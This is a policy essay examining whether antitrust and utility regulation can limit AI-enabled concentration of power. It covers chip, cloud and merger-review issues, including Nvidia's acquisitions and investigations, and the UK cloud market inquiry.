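# Which kinds of AI-enabled power concentration antitrust and utility regulation can check

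## The routes to power through AI and the laws that might limit them

Governments have long used antitrust law and public utility regulation to limit the power of private companies. Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, forbids agreements, mergers and conduct that suppress competition. Utility regulation covers networks where competition is not expected to work, such as railway tracks or electricity grids, and determines whom the owner must serve and what it may charge. Since 2022 the European Union and the United Kingdom have added standing rules for the largest digital platforms, which borrow from both traditions. Legislators wrote none of these laws to stop artificial intelligence from concentrating power, and whether the laws can do so depends on where the power comes from.

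The AI industry is a chain of suppliers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides it into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. At the time, ChatGPT was an application built on an OpenAI model, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Competition is weakest in chips and cloud computing. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, counts a single maker of the lithography machines that chip factories need (the Dutch firm ASML), one chip manufacturer far ahead of the rest, one dominant chip designer, and three large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The model layer is more competitive, and the application layer is the most competitive.

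### Market power and power over people

A firm has market power when it can raise prices or worsen terms without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable. Power concentration is a broader concept, in which a few people or organisations gain the ability to make decisions for many others without effective checks. The two often occur together, but either can exist alone.

Market power and political power can exist separately. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a company that dominates cancer-diagnosis software because it owns data that nobody else has. Its market power lets it overcharge hospitals and neglect accuracy, which seriously harms patients, but gives it no control over elections, courts or armies. In *The Political Content of Antitrust*, Pitofsky (1979) supposed that one wealthy family bought the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. The family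 would have enormous influence on national politics, but it could charge no more for each paper than the previous owner did, because a Chicago paper and a Houston paper barely compete for readers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) centres on the danger of a head of state whose army consists of AI systems loyal to one person. Such a leader would have political power without selling anything.

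AI could lead to power of either kind by several routes. Companies could control the chips, cloud capacity or electricity on which everyone else's AI depends. They could hold data that rivals cannot collect, or keep the most capable models for themselves and choose who else may use them. They could use money and expertise to steer government, and officials could use AI to govern without the cooperation of the people who now staff the state. AI developers could also make agreements with one another, whether to divide a market or to slow down for safety. Laws about markets can apply to chips, cloud capacity, electricity, data and models because these have owners and customers, which political power often lacks.

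### The antitrust statutes

American antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement, and private parties can also sue. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* notes that states have their own antitrust laws and may also challenge mergers under the federal ones.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so a company acting alone cannot break it. It outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade", which read literally would forbid two lawyers from forming a partnership. According to the FTC's guide to the statutes, the Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Courts weigh most agreements case by case but condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, almost automatically. In a 1927 case against a cartel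 of pottery makers, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the fixed prices were reasonable, because somebody would then have had to keep checking them.

Section 2 deals with the conduct of single firms. The U.S. Code's *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty* (2023) sets the maximum penalty for monopolising, or attempting to, at a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. Justice Antonin Scalia restated the two parts of monopolisation in the US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) (*Trinko*). The firm must hold monopoly power in a defined market, and must have gained or kept it wilfully, by something other than "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Charging monopoly prices is lawful, and Scalia called it "an important element of the free-market system"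 because the prospect of such prices encourages people to take risks.

The FTC advises that courts seldom find monopoly power where a firm has less than half of the sales in its market, and that some courts have required a much larger share. Microsoft's monopoly in operating systems for personal computers was not itself illegal. The company broke the law by protecting that monopoly when it put its own web browser on every copy of Windows that it sold to computer makers and made rival browsers technically awkward to use. Because size alone is lawful, an AI developer that pulled far ahead of all others by doing better research would not violate section 2, however much influence the lead gave it.

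Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers and acquisitions, and it allows enforcers to act on a forecast. It bars any deal that is likely to weaken competition substantially or to push a market towards monopoly. To judge that likelihood the agencies begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of every firm in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the results, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The threshold for a "highly concentrated" market is 1,800, which falls between the scores for six equal firms (1,667) and five (2,000).

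When firms with shares a and b merge, (a + b)² replaces a² + b² in the index, which rises by 2ab. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2023, the agencies presume a merger illegal if it adds more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with over 30 percent of the market. The companies can rebut the presumption, but the higher the numbers, the stronger the evidence they need. The 1,800 threshold dates from 1982; the agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. In February 2025 both agencies confirmed that the new guidelines remain in effect, as WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reports, although many had expected the Trump administration to drop them.

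The index has two limits that matter for AI. It applies when companies merge, so three cloud companies of equal size would score 3,333, far above the line, without breaking any law. It also depends on how a court defines the market. If two chip companies hold 20 and 5 percent of sales, their merger adds 200 points. If the court counts other processors as substitutes and the market doubles in size, the same companies hold 10 and 2.5 percent and their merger adds only 50. Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, regard this as the particular difficulty of the AI sector, because nobody has settled whether chips, cloud services and models are separate markets or one integrated product.

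### The tools of utility regulation

Utility law grew up around natural monopolies, markets that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Laying a second set of water pipes down every street would waste money, so governments let one company lay the pipes and then regulated it. Over time they built up a set of tools, which they have combined differently from one industry to the next:

- Common carriage: the company must serve all comers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Regulators traditionally made it file its prices, called tariffs, and publish them, so that any customer could see what others paid.
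- Duty to serve: the company must supply the customers in its territory, including those it would rather drop, and must keep the service running.
- Rate control: a regulator sets or approves prices, aiming to stop the company from cutting output to raise prices while leaving it a reasonable return on the capital it has invested.
- Structural separation: the owner of a bottleneck may not also own businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that a railway with a coal mine could not favour its own coal.
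- Entry licences: nobody may operate without the government's permission. The licence carries the other duties as conditions and often keeps rivals out, as when New York's local telephone company enjoyed an exclusive franchise before 1996.
- Interconnection and interoperability: the company must let other networks or products work with its own.

The tools depend on one another. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a cloud company separated from its AI business could still refuse customers it disliked or charge them ruinous prices, so separation needs to be paired with common carriage. Common carriage in turn does little for customers who can't afford the price, so it needs rate control. Narechania and Sitaraman rate separation as the easiest to enforce, because a regulator need only check whether the company owns the forbidden business, whereas enforcing equal treatment requires monitoring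 how the company behaves.

Some of these tools can increase concentrated power. An entry licence shields its holder from competition and gives whoever grants it a say over who may take part in the industry. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, from a site run by a technology industry association, lists government authorisation among the defining features of a utility, along with an essential and mostly undifferentiated commodity such as gas or water. Computing capacity comes fairly close to that description, but frontier models, the most capable at a given time, fit it less well because they differ in what they can do and their makers replace them often.

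### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

Antitrust law mostly acts ex post, punishing or undoing conduct after someone has proved it harmful. Merger review is the main exception. Utility duties are ex ante, so they bind a company before it has done anything wrong. Cave (2021), in *What Lessons Can Be Drawn for Digital Platforms*, asked whether ordinary competition law had been enough for traditional networks and answered "a resounding no". He saw opinion moving the same way on the largest digital platforms.

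Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), the European Commission designates certain very large platforms as gatekeepers, which must then meet a list of duties whether or not they have been found to abuse their position. The UK's competition authority can give a firm strategic market status (SMS) and write conduct rules specifically for it. According to *EU Big Tech Laws* (de Streel, 2026), the main goal of the DMA and its companion, the Digital Services Act, is to spread out and better govern the power of the big technology companies. That is a broader purpose than American courts now allow for antitrust law.

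Narechania and Sitaraman make the fullest case for taking the same approach to AI. They begin with how hard it now is for antitrust plaintiffs to win in American courts. A cloud company might sell computing below cost until a new competitor failed, but since 1993 the Supreme Court has required the plaintiff to show that the company would probably recoup its losses. Or the company might charge rival model developers a high price for computing while selling its own model cheaply. Internet providers brought a similar complaint against AT&T over its telephone lines and lost in 2009. The Court held that because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, it had no duty to leave them a workable profit margin.

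Some lower courts have used the essential facilities doctrine to order a monopolist to share an asset. The plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the asset, competitors cannot practicably duplicate it, the monopolist has denied them access, and granting access is feasible. Cloud infrastructure, data and large models might all qualify. In *Trinko*, however, the Supreme Court neither recognised nor repudiated the doctrine, and it warned that forced sharing may weaken everyone's incentive to invest.

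Relying on lawsuits would cause problems even if precedents were more favorable to plaintiffs. By the time a plaintiff wins, customers may have built their businesses around the dominant supplier, which a judge can't easily reverse. Each case binds only its own defendant, and the agencies have small budgets. Private companies could sue instead, but an AI developer that rents computing from a cloud company has good reason not to sue it. Judges also know less about the technology than a specialist agency would, and their precedents are hard to revise when the technology changes.

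Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common objection that AI moves too fast for rules written in advance. They argue that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, because chips and data centres remain expensive and few companies can supply them. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, named after the author of a 1980 book on the control of technology. Early on, regulators know too little to act with confidence, but by the time they know enough, the industry has become strong enough to stop them. Narechania and Sitaraman don't expect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to solve the problem, because these models still need chips and usually a cloud to run on.

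The claim of stability is stronger for chips and cloud capacity than for models. Sitaraman's own later essay opens with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched or beat the leading American models with a fraction of their resources. The essay describes no comparable challenge to ASML or TSMC. Regulators can therefore predict with some confidence which companies a rule for chips or cloud capacity will cover, but a rule written for the leading model developer may target a company that has since lost its lead.

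Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2020), in *Regulating Multisided Platforms*, object more generally that utility-style rules risk stifling the innovation that has let newcomers displace internet companies once thought unbeatable. Customers can often use several platforms at once, which they could never do with water mains, and this helps new companies get started. Narechania and Sitaraman think regulation can instead encourage innovation. They cite the early internet, where rules kept carriers from favouring their own services and the market for applications flourished. They also accept that a badly designed rule can keep newcomers out, and they would hold off on separating chips from cloud computing because producing the two together may bring benefits.

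Narechania and Sitaraman prefer agencies to courts partly because agencies respond to political change and public opinion. That is an advantage when the danger comes from a company. But when the concern is concentrated power in general, it is also a risk, because an agency may respond to a president who wants to reward friendly AI companies and punish the others. Judges, whom Narechania and Sitaraman fault for their distance from politics, are better placed to resist such a president.

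### Does antitrust have political aims?

For about half a century, most American judges and enforcers have applied some version of the consumer-welfare view, which Chicago School economists and lawyers did most to spread. On this view, antitrust law exists to protect buyers from higher prices, lower output and worse quality, and other laws should deal with a company's political influence.

Pitofsky, a law professor who joined the FTC soon after writing the article, called the exclusion of political values from antitrust "bad history, bad policy, and bad law". The article names three political concerns. The first is that concentrated economic power may breed antidemocratic pressure. The second is that private decisions by a few people should not determine everyone else's welfare. The third is that if a few giants came to dominate the economy, the state would have to take a much larger part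 in running it, which would concentrate power in the state.

The best evidence for this reading comes from 1950, when Congress strengthened section 7 of the Clayton Act. Emanuel Celler, a sponsor of the bill, read out a report that blamed German industrial monopolies for bringing Hitler to power. His co-sponsor Estes Kefauver warned that people who lose control of their economic welfare also lose "the means to direct their political future". Pitofsky found that almost every supporter who spoke expressed the same fear.

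Critics reply that such aims are too vague to apply, and that a court that took them seriously would have no reason to stop short of breaking every industry into tiny firms. Pitofsky answered that these aims should be secondary. They should help set the thresholds in general rules, such as how much concentration a merger may cause, and at most break a tie in a single case. The economic approach is also less exact than its defenders suppose. If the sixth and eighth largest firms in a market of ten merge, no economist can reliably tell whether the merger will increase competition by creating a stronger firm or reduce it by removing a rival.

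The dispute is still live. Historians and lawyers have gone back to the older tradition, and Crane and Novak (2023), in *Antimonopoly and American Democracy*, describe its revival on both right and left. *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law* *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law*

 argues that some of the school's own founders shared the political worry before their successors dropped it. On the other side, the International Center for Law and Economics' *Should Antitrust Enforcement Account for Socially Desirable, but Otherwise Anticompetitive, Objectives?* complains that political aims invite officials to protect the stakeholders they favour. That complaint deserves weight here, because an official who may block a merger on political grounds has gained power too.

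Even if Pitofsky is right, the political aims add less than one might hope. He conceded that no legislator in 1950 had proposed blocking a merger solely or mainly for its effect on democracy; a plaintiff still had to show harm to competition. The family with twenty newspapers is hard to fit under that rule. Pitofsky thought the Sherman Act was flexible enough to stop the family if Congress failed to pass a special law, but such a case would rest almost entirely on the political concern, and *Trinko* gives courts little encouragement to decide a case on that basis.

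### Four questions for each route

The same four questions apply to every route by which AI could concentrate power:

1. Does the law have jurisdiction?
2. Is there a bottleneck it can identify?
3. Does the remedy reduce power, or only price?
4. Does it arrive in time?

Jurisdiction is usually clear for companies because they trade. It is less clear when a developer keeps a model for its own use, and even less clear when the actor is a government department. The question about bottlenecks arises because nearly every tool described above requires a definite target, whether a market with clear boundaries, a facility that rivals cannot duplicate, or a platform that a regulator can designate.

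Remedies that otherwise look alike differ in how much control they leave the owner. If a regulator halves the price of computing, every customer benefits, but the same owner still runs the data centres and, unless it has a duty to serve, still decides who can use them. Structural separation removes a line of business from that owner's control.

The dispute behind *Trinko* allows a comparison of how long regulation and antitrust litigation take. Late in 1999, rival telephone companies complained that Verizon was leaving their customers' orders unfilled. By the following summer, state and federal regulators had investigated, made Verizon pay a total of $13 million, and lifted the extra supervision they had imposed. In 2000, a law firm that was a customer of one of the rivals filed an antitrust suit over the same failure, and it lost in the Supreme Court in January 2004.

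## Control of AI chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors. Each depends on suppliers on three continents, and in most stages of production, a single company makes most of the sales. Several of these suppliers could influence who gets to build frontier models, but not all of them would gain from doing so.

### From lithography machines to software

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes and sells for more than $200 million each. Its customers are a handful of chipmakers. ASML can decide who manufactures advanced chips, subject to export licences, but it doesn't directly control who uses them.

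TSMC makes chips that other companies design. The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmakers' revenue at about 70 percent in 2025, roughly ten times Samsung's, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Nvidia, its rival AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for AI processors. TSMC also does much of the packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and a shortage of packaging has at times limited how many AI chips anyone could ship. In a shortage TSMC has to divide its capacity among the designers, but it sells no chips of its own, so it gains little by withholding capacity from one to help another.

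AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. SK Hynix sold more than half in 2025, and Samsung and Micron sold the rest. If SK Hynix had exactly half and the others a quarter each, the market's HHI would be 3,750, about twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. A merger between any two of the three companies would face a strong presumption of illegality.

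Nvidia leads in chip design, and common estimates for 2025 gave it 80 percent or more of the AI processors sold to outside customers. Google and Amazon also design chips, largely for their own data centres. The research group Epoch AI included those chips in a count around the start of 2026 and put Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at a little over 60 percent. An antitrust plaintiff would prefer the higher figure, but both exceed 50 percent, the level below which courts seldom find monopoly power.

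Software and networking strengthen Nvidia's position. Programmers write for its chips with CUDA, software that Nvidia has developed since the 2000s and that works only with those chips. A developer who changes supplier may have to rewrite and retest years of code. According to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026), France's competition authority warned of the industry's dependence on CUDA in a 2024 market study. Nvidia also sells the equipment that links thousands of processors to work as one machine, a business it gained by buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020.

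Of all these suppliers, Nvidia comes closest to choosing who builds frontier models. When orders exceed supply, it decides which to fill first, and it owns stakes in some of the companies that are waiting. Some developers could keep training models even if Nvidia refused to supply them. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's. But a developer that turned to Google or Amazon would be relying on a company that sells competing models.

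### Conduct that antitrust law forbids

A monopolist can usually choose its customers, but it can't punish them for dealing with a rival. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the only daily newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from local businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. The Supreme Court held that the newspaper was attempting to monopolise. If Nvidia moved cloud companies down its queue for chips for buying from AMD, a court could apply the same reasoning.

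In 2009 the FTC accused Intel of using threats and rewards to keep computer makers from buying AMD's processors. In a 2010 settlement, Intel agreed not to pay computer makers for exclusivity or retaliate against those that bought from others. A similar order against an AI chip supplier would reduce its control over both customers and prices, but evidence would be hard to get. In a shortage nearly everyone waits for chips, so a customer who waits longer than others can't easily prove why, and one who complains may fear an even longer wait.

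Exclusive contracts are easier to prove because the exclusivity condition is usually in writing. Section 3 of the Clayton Act bars a seller from requiring its buyers to avoid a competitor's goods where this may substantially lessen competition. The section covers only goods, so it applies to chip sales but not to cloud rentals of the same chips, which are services.

Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take another. A plaintiff must show that the products are separate, that the seller has market power over the first, that buyers could get it only by taking the second, and that the arrangement affects a substantial amount of trade. Nvidia would be tying if it refused to sell processors to customers who would not buy its networking equipment. It could answer that the two work best as a single system, and the court would have to decide whether customers want to buy them separately.

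CUDA is harder to challenge. Nvidia gives the software away, and CUDA is incompatible with other chips because of its design, not because of a condition of sale. Judges are reluctant to second-guess product design, although the Microsoft case shows they will when a design shuts out rivals and the company can't justify it. Even if a lawsuit succeeded, developers' existing code would still be written for CUDA.

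The FTC is reportedly investigating another chip designer, Arm, over a possible refusal to deal. Arm is a British company, majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, that licenses processor designs to much of the industry. Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, who said the FTC wants to know whether Arm will refuse licences, or offer worse ones, while it develops its own chips. Arm announced plans in March 2026 to design its own processors, which could bring in $15 billion a year within five years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026). Qualcomm, a large licensee, complained to the European Commission in 2024, and South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul offices in 2025. Arm calls Qualcomm's allegations baseless and an attempt to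 gain leverage in a commercial dispute. Several of Arm's customers, including Google and Amazon, welcomed its plans.

The central processors that Arm licenses work alongside AI processors in many data centres, so the inquiry bears on AI as well as phones. It would also test how much of the duty to deal remains after *Trinko*. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket that it had long sold with the owner of the fourth. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger owner, partly because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a smaller rival. Arm likewise has a long record of profitable licensing. However, *Trinko* placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under section 2, and a company that merely charged more for its licences would probably fall outside that boundary.

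The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes an inquiry into Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it has pressured buyers. The US inquiry was still an investigation in late October 2026. French officials raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in July 2026 their chief investigator said the French inquiry was near its end but gave no date for a decision. Digital Watch's *Nvidia faces French antitrust charges over competition concerns* lists Nvidia's CUDA software and its investments in specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave among the French concerns, and puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

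Neither investigation could make Nvidia's lead illegal if the company won it with better products. Antitrust law can also do little about scarcity. A court can order Nvidia to stop retaliating against AMD's customers, but the order won't produce more chips, and Nvidia could still favour some customers for other reasons when filling orders. A common-carriage rule could require Nvidia to allocate chips by published criteria, but US law imposes no such duty on chipmakers, and the EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't list chips among the services for which a company can become a gatekeeper. An American court also couldn't easily break up ASML or TSMC, whose main operations are abroad.

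### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Enforcers have an easier task under merger law because they can act before any harm occurs. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, arguing that Nvidia could use its control of Arm's designs against rivals that depended on them. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. The lawsuit kept Nvidia, which already sold the leading AI processors, from acquiring a second bottleneck. If the deal had closed, a later case about Nvidia's conduct could not easily have undone it.

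In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share open-weight models, for about $12.93 billion. Nvidia said that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that his counterpart at Hugging Face had approached Nvidia about the sale.

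The HHI is of no use here because the two companies mostly sell different things, so combining them adds little or nothing to any market's score. The 2023 merger guidelines have separate tests for such deals, based on whether the merged company could limit rivals' access to something they need or entrench a dominant position. Justice Department officials reportedly followed that approach, asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use the site to hurt rivals. Reuters cited two unnamed people for these details, and EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) adds that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, though not the specific questions. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

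Nvidia could favour its own chips on Hugging Face without closing the site to anyone. It might make models run well on its processors first and on AMD's months later, or show developers its own products by default. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) presents the purchase as part of a push into the software and tools that AI developers use. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that the antitrust reviews will depend on whether the platform stays neutral between chipmakers.

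Nvidia promises that developers will be free to choose their models, clouds and processors, and that nobody will need its chips to use the site. But this doesn't commit Nvidia to supporting every rival's chips equally well or equally soon. The promise is also much less binding than a condition a regulator can enforce, and even formal conditions need policing. China's regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included limits on bundling, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law.

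In Europe, the worry extends to dependence on American technology. *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (Ossowski, 2026) predicts close scrutiny of the deal in Paris and Brussels. Hugging Face's founders are French, and half of its employees work in Paris. The article quotes no official who objects to the deal, but PYMNTS's *EU Antitrust Chief Raises Concerns Over Big Tech Control of AI* (2026) reported in March that the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, had already voiced concern about large companies' growing influence across AI. Ossowski also sees a possible benefit, because European governments and companies can run open models on their own computers instead of sending data to foreign providers. If Nvidia's money keeps those models plentiful, the purchase could make Europe less dependent on closed models but more dependent on Nvidia.

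Hugging Face is a weaker bottleneck than ASML or TSMC. Anyone with enough storage can copy an open-weight model to another website, so Nvidia could not make existing models disappear. Drawing Hugging Face's users, and the software built around it, to a rival site would be harder.

### Deals too small to review

Whether a competition authority can examine a merger often depends on how much the companies sell. The United States looks mainly at the value of the deal, and companies must report most acquisitions above roughly $130 million. The EU looks at sales, and its main test requires at least two of the companies to each have EU sales above €250 million. An alternative test lowers that figure to €100 million but adds sales requirements in at least three member states.

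Young AI companies can be worth a great deal before they sell much. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies annual sales of about $150 million (€130 million). With sales that low, the deal can't meet the EU's main test for merger review, and it could meet the alternative test only if more than three quarters of Hugging Face's sales were in Europe. One of the largest acquisitions in AI therefore probably falls below the EU's own thresholds.

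Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI processors, shows how the European Commission can still review a deal that falls below the usual merger thresholds. Nvidia paid about $700 million, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia's $700 million Run:ai acquisition under EU review*, but Run:ai had negligible revenue. Italy used a national power to "call in" deals below the thresholds, then asked the Commission to take over under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer mergers to the Commission.

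The call-in led to a review of the deal but did not stop it. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, concluding that it raised no competition concerns in Europe, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, regretted the decision in its statement *European Commission*. It and other organisations had asked for an in-depth investigation because they thought Run:ai's software would reinforce Nvidia's dominance in processors.

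Nvidia nevertheless sued in January 2025 over the Commission's decision to take the case. Four months earlier, in a dispute over the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test maker Grail, the Court of Justice had ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves. The Run:ai deal was the first referral the Commission accepted after that ruling, according to the law firm Weil. Nvidia argues that the Commission flouted the ruling, Foo reported for Reuters. The Commission says it needs Article 22 to catch "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to shut it down.

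The EU courts' judgment was still pending in early December 2026. It can't undo the Run:ai purchase, but it may affect who reviews the next such deal. Geoffrey Gray, an Irish official, called a possible Commission defeat a "huge headache" (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). If countries could not refer the deals they call in to the Commission, several national authorities might review the same merger at different times.

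Other countries have changed their merger-review thresholds. Germany can review a purchase worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, even if it has few sales. Since January 2025 the UK has been able to review an acquisition when one company has at least a third of a market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, provided the other company has some connection with the UK. The other company needs no minimum revenue, so this test is much better suited to purchases of AI start-ups.

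### Investments and team hires

A company can also gain influence over a rival or a customer without buying it. FTC staff studied this in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the developers in return for shares or a cut of revenue. Some also gained rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to restrict the developer's dealings with others. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' computing services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change supplier, limit other companies' access to computing and talent, and give investors sensitive information. They did not find that any partnership broke the law.

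Reporting rules can miss these arrangements because the rules are based on recognised forms of ownership. In the United States, an investor in an unincorporated business, such as the limited-liability company through which Microsoft invested in OpenAI, generally has to report the investment only when it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the business closes. An investor with less can still influence a developer that depends on it for computing. That dependence deepens when the investor pays in computing, or in cash that the developer must spend on computing. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips.

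In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the designs of Groq, which develops chips for running trained models, and hired several of its executives, including its founder. The deal was worth about $20 billion and did not involve buying shares in Groq. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that the department opened an inquiry soon afterwards and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Investigators want to know whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid merger review. Nvidia can point out that Groq still exists and is free to license its technology to others, but Groq could nonetheless be too weak to compete as it did before.

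Federal reporting rules require enforcers to disregard any device adopted to avoid filing and to look at the substance of a transaction. Enforcers would still have to show that a licence and a set of job offers amounted to an acquisition. Even if they succeeded, the penalty would likely be small. The maximum fine for failing to report was about $53,000 a day in 2025, so a year-long violation would cost about $19 million, around a thousandth of the price of the Groq deal. Stanciuc describes an order to unwind the arrangement as unlikely. Unwinding it would also mean reassembling a team, which would be much harder than selling a block of shares.

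British law offers a clearer way to review deals between AI companies as mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and licensed its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that the team and its know-how counted as part of a business, so it could treat the arrangement as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. In March 2025 the CMA ended a longer inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained the further control needed for a merger investigation. The same month, the US Justice Department dropped its request in the search monopoly case that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments.

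Supporters of these deals argue that they create competition. Training a frontier model costs far more than most start-ups can raise elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic might never have challenged Google's own models without money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An Nvidia spokesperson defended the Groq deal as the American system "working as designed to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". Investors may also put more money into new chip companies if they know a large company could later pay for the technology.

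The argument is strongest when the money goes to a customer that can choose between suppliers. In October 2025 AMD, a challenger to Nvidia, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares as OpenAI bought its chips, which helped AMD win a major customer. The argument is weaker for Nvidia's deal with Groq, a rival chip company, because Groq's founder moved to Nvidia as part of it. Investments in model developers can both add competitors in the market for models and make those competitors more dependent on the same suppliers.

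## Control of cloud capacity

Companies that can't get enough AI chips, or don't want to run their own data centres, can rent computing power from a cloud provider. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They rent out processing, storage and networking, and sell databases and other software for building applications.

A cloud provider can gain power over its customers by making it expensive for them to leave. When AI chips are scarce, it can also decide who gets them. British and European regulators have concentrated on the cost of leaving.

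### How a provider keeps its customers

The most detailed evidence comes from the UK CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, which ran from October 2023 to July 2025. According to its *Summary of final decision* (2025), less than 1 percent of customers change provider each year. Large customers often use several providers at once but usually spend most of their money with one.

One reason is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's data centres. At 5 cents a gigabyte, copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to a rival would cost $50,000. A customer that stores data with one provider and analyses it with another could pay the fee each time it transfers data. The CMA found that the fees most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. They also discourage rivals from competing for these customers, because a rival's offer has to be good enough to make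 up for the fee.

Proprietary features may deter switching more than egress fees do. Each provider has its own databases, security controls and programming interfaces, so a customer that moves has to rewrite software and retrain staff. The French provider OVHcloud told the CMA that such technical barriers are "the most important obstacle to switching or multi-cloud", according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. OVHcloud is not neutral, since it would gain if customers could move more easily. But if it is right, abolishing egress fees will leave most of the difficulty of switching in place.

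Microsoft has an extra advantage because many businesses depend on its software. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server than some cloud customers pay when buying directly. In most cases, customers who already own licences can't use them on AWS or Google. The CMA estimated the profit margins of Microsoft's rivals on services that include this software and found the margins consistent with partial foreclosure, in which a company weakens its rivals without driving them out.

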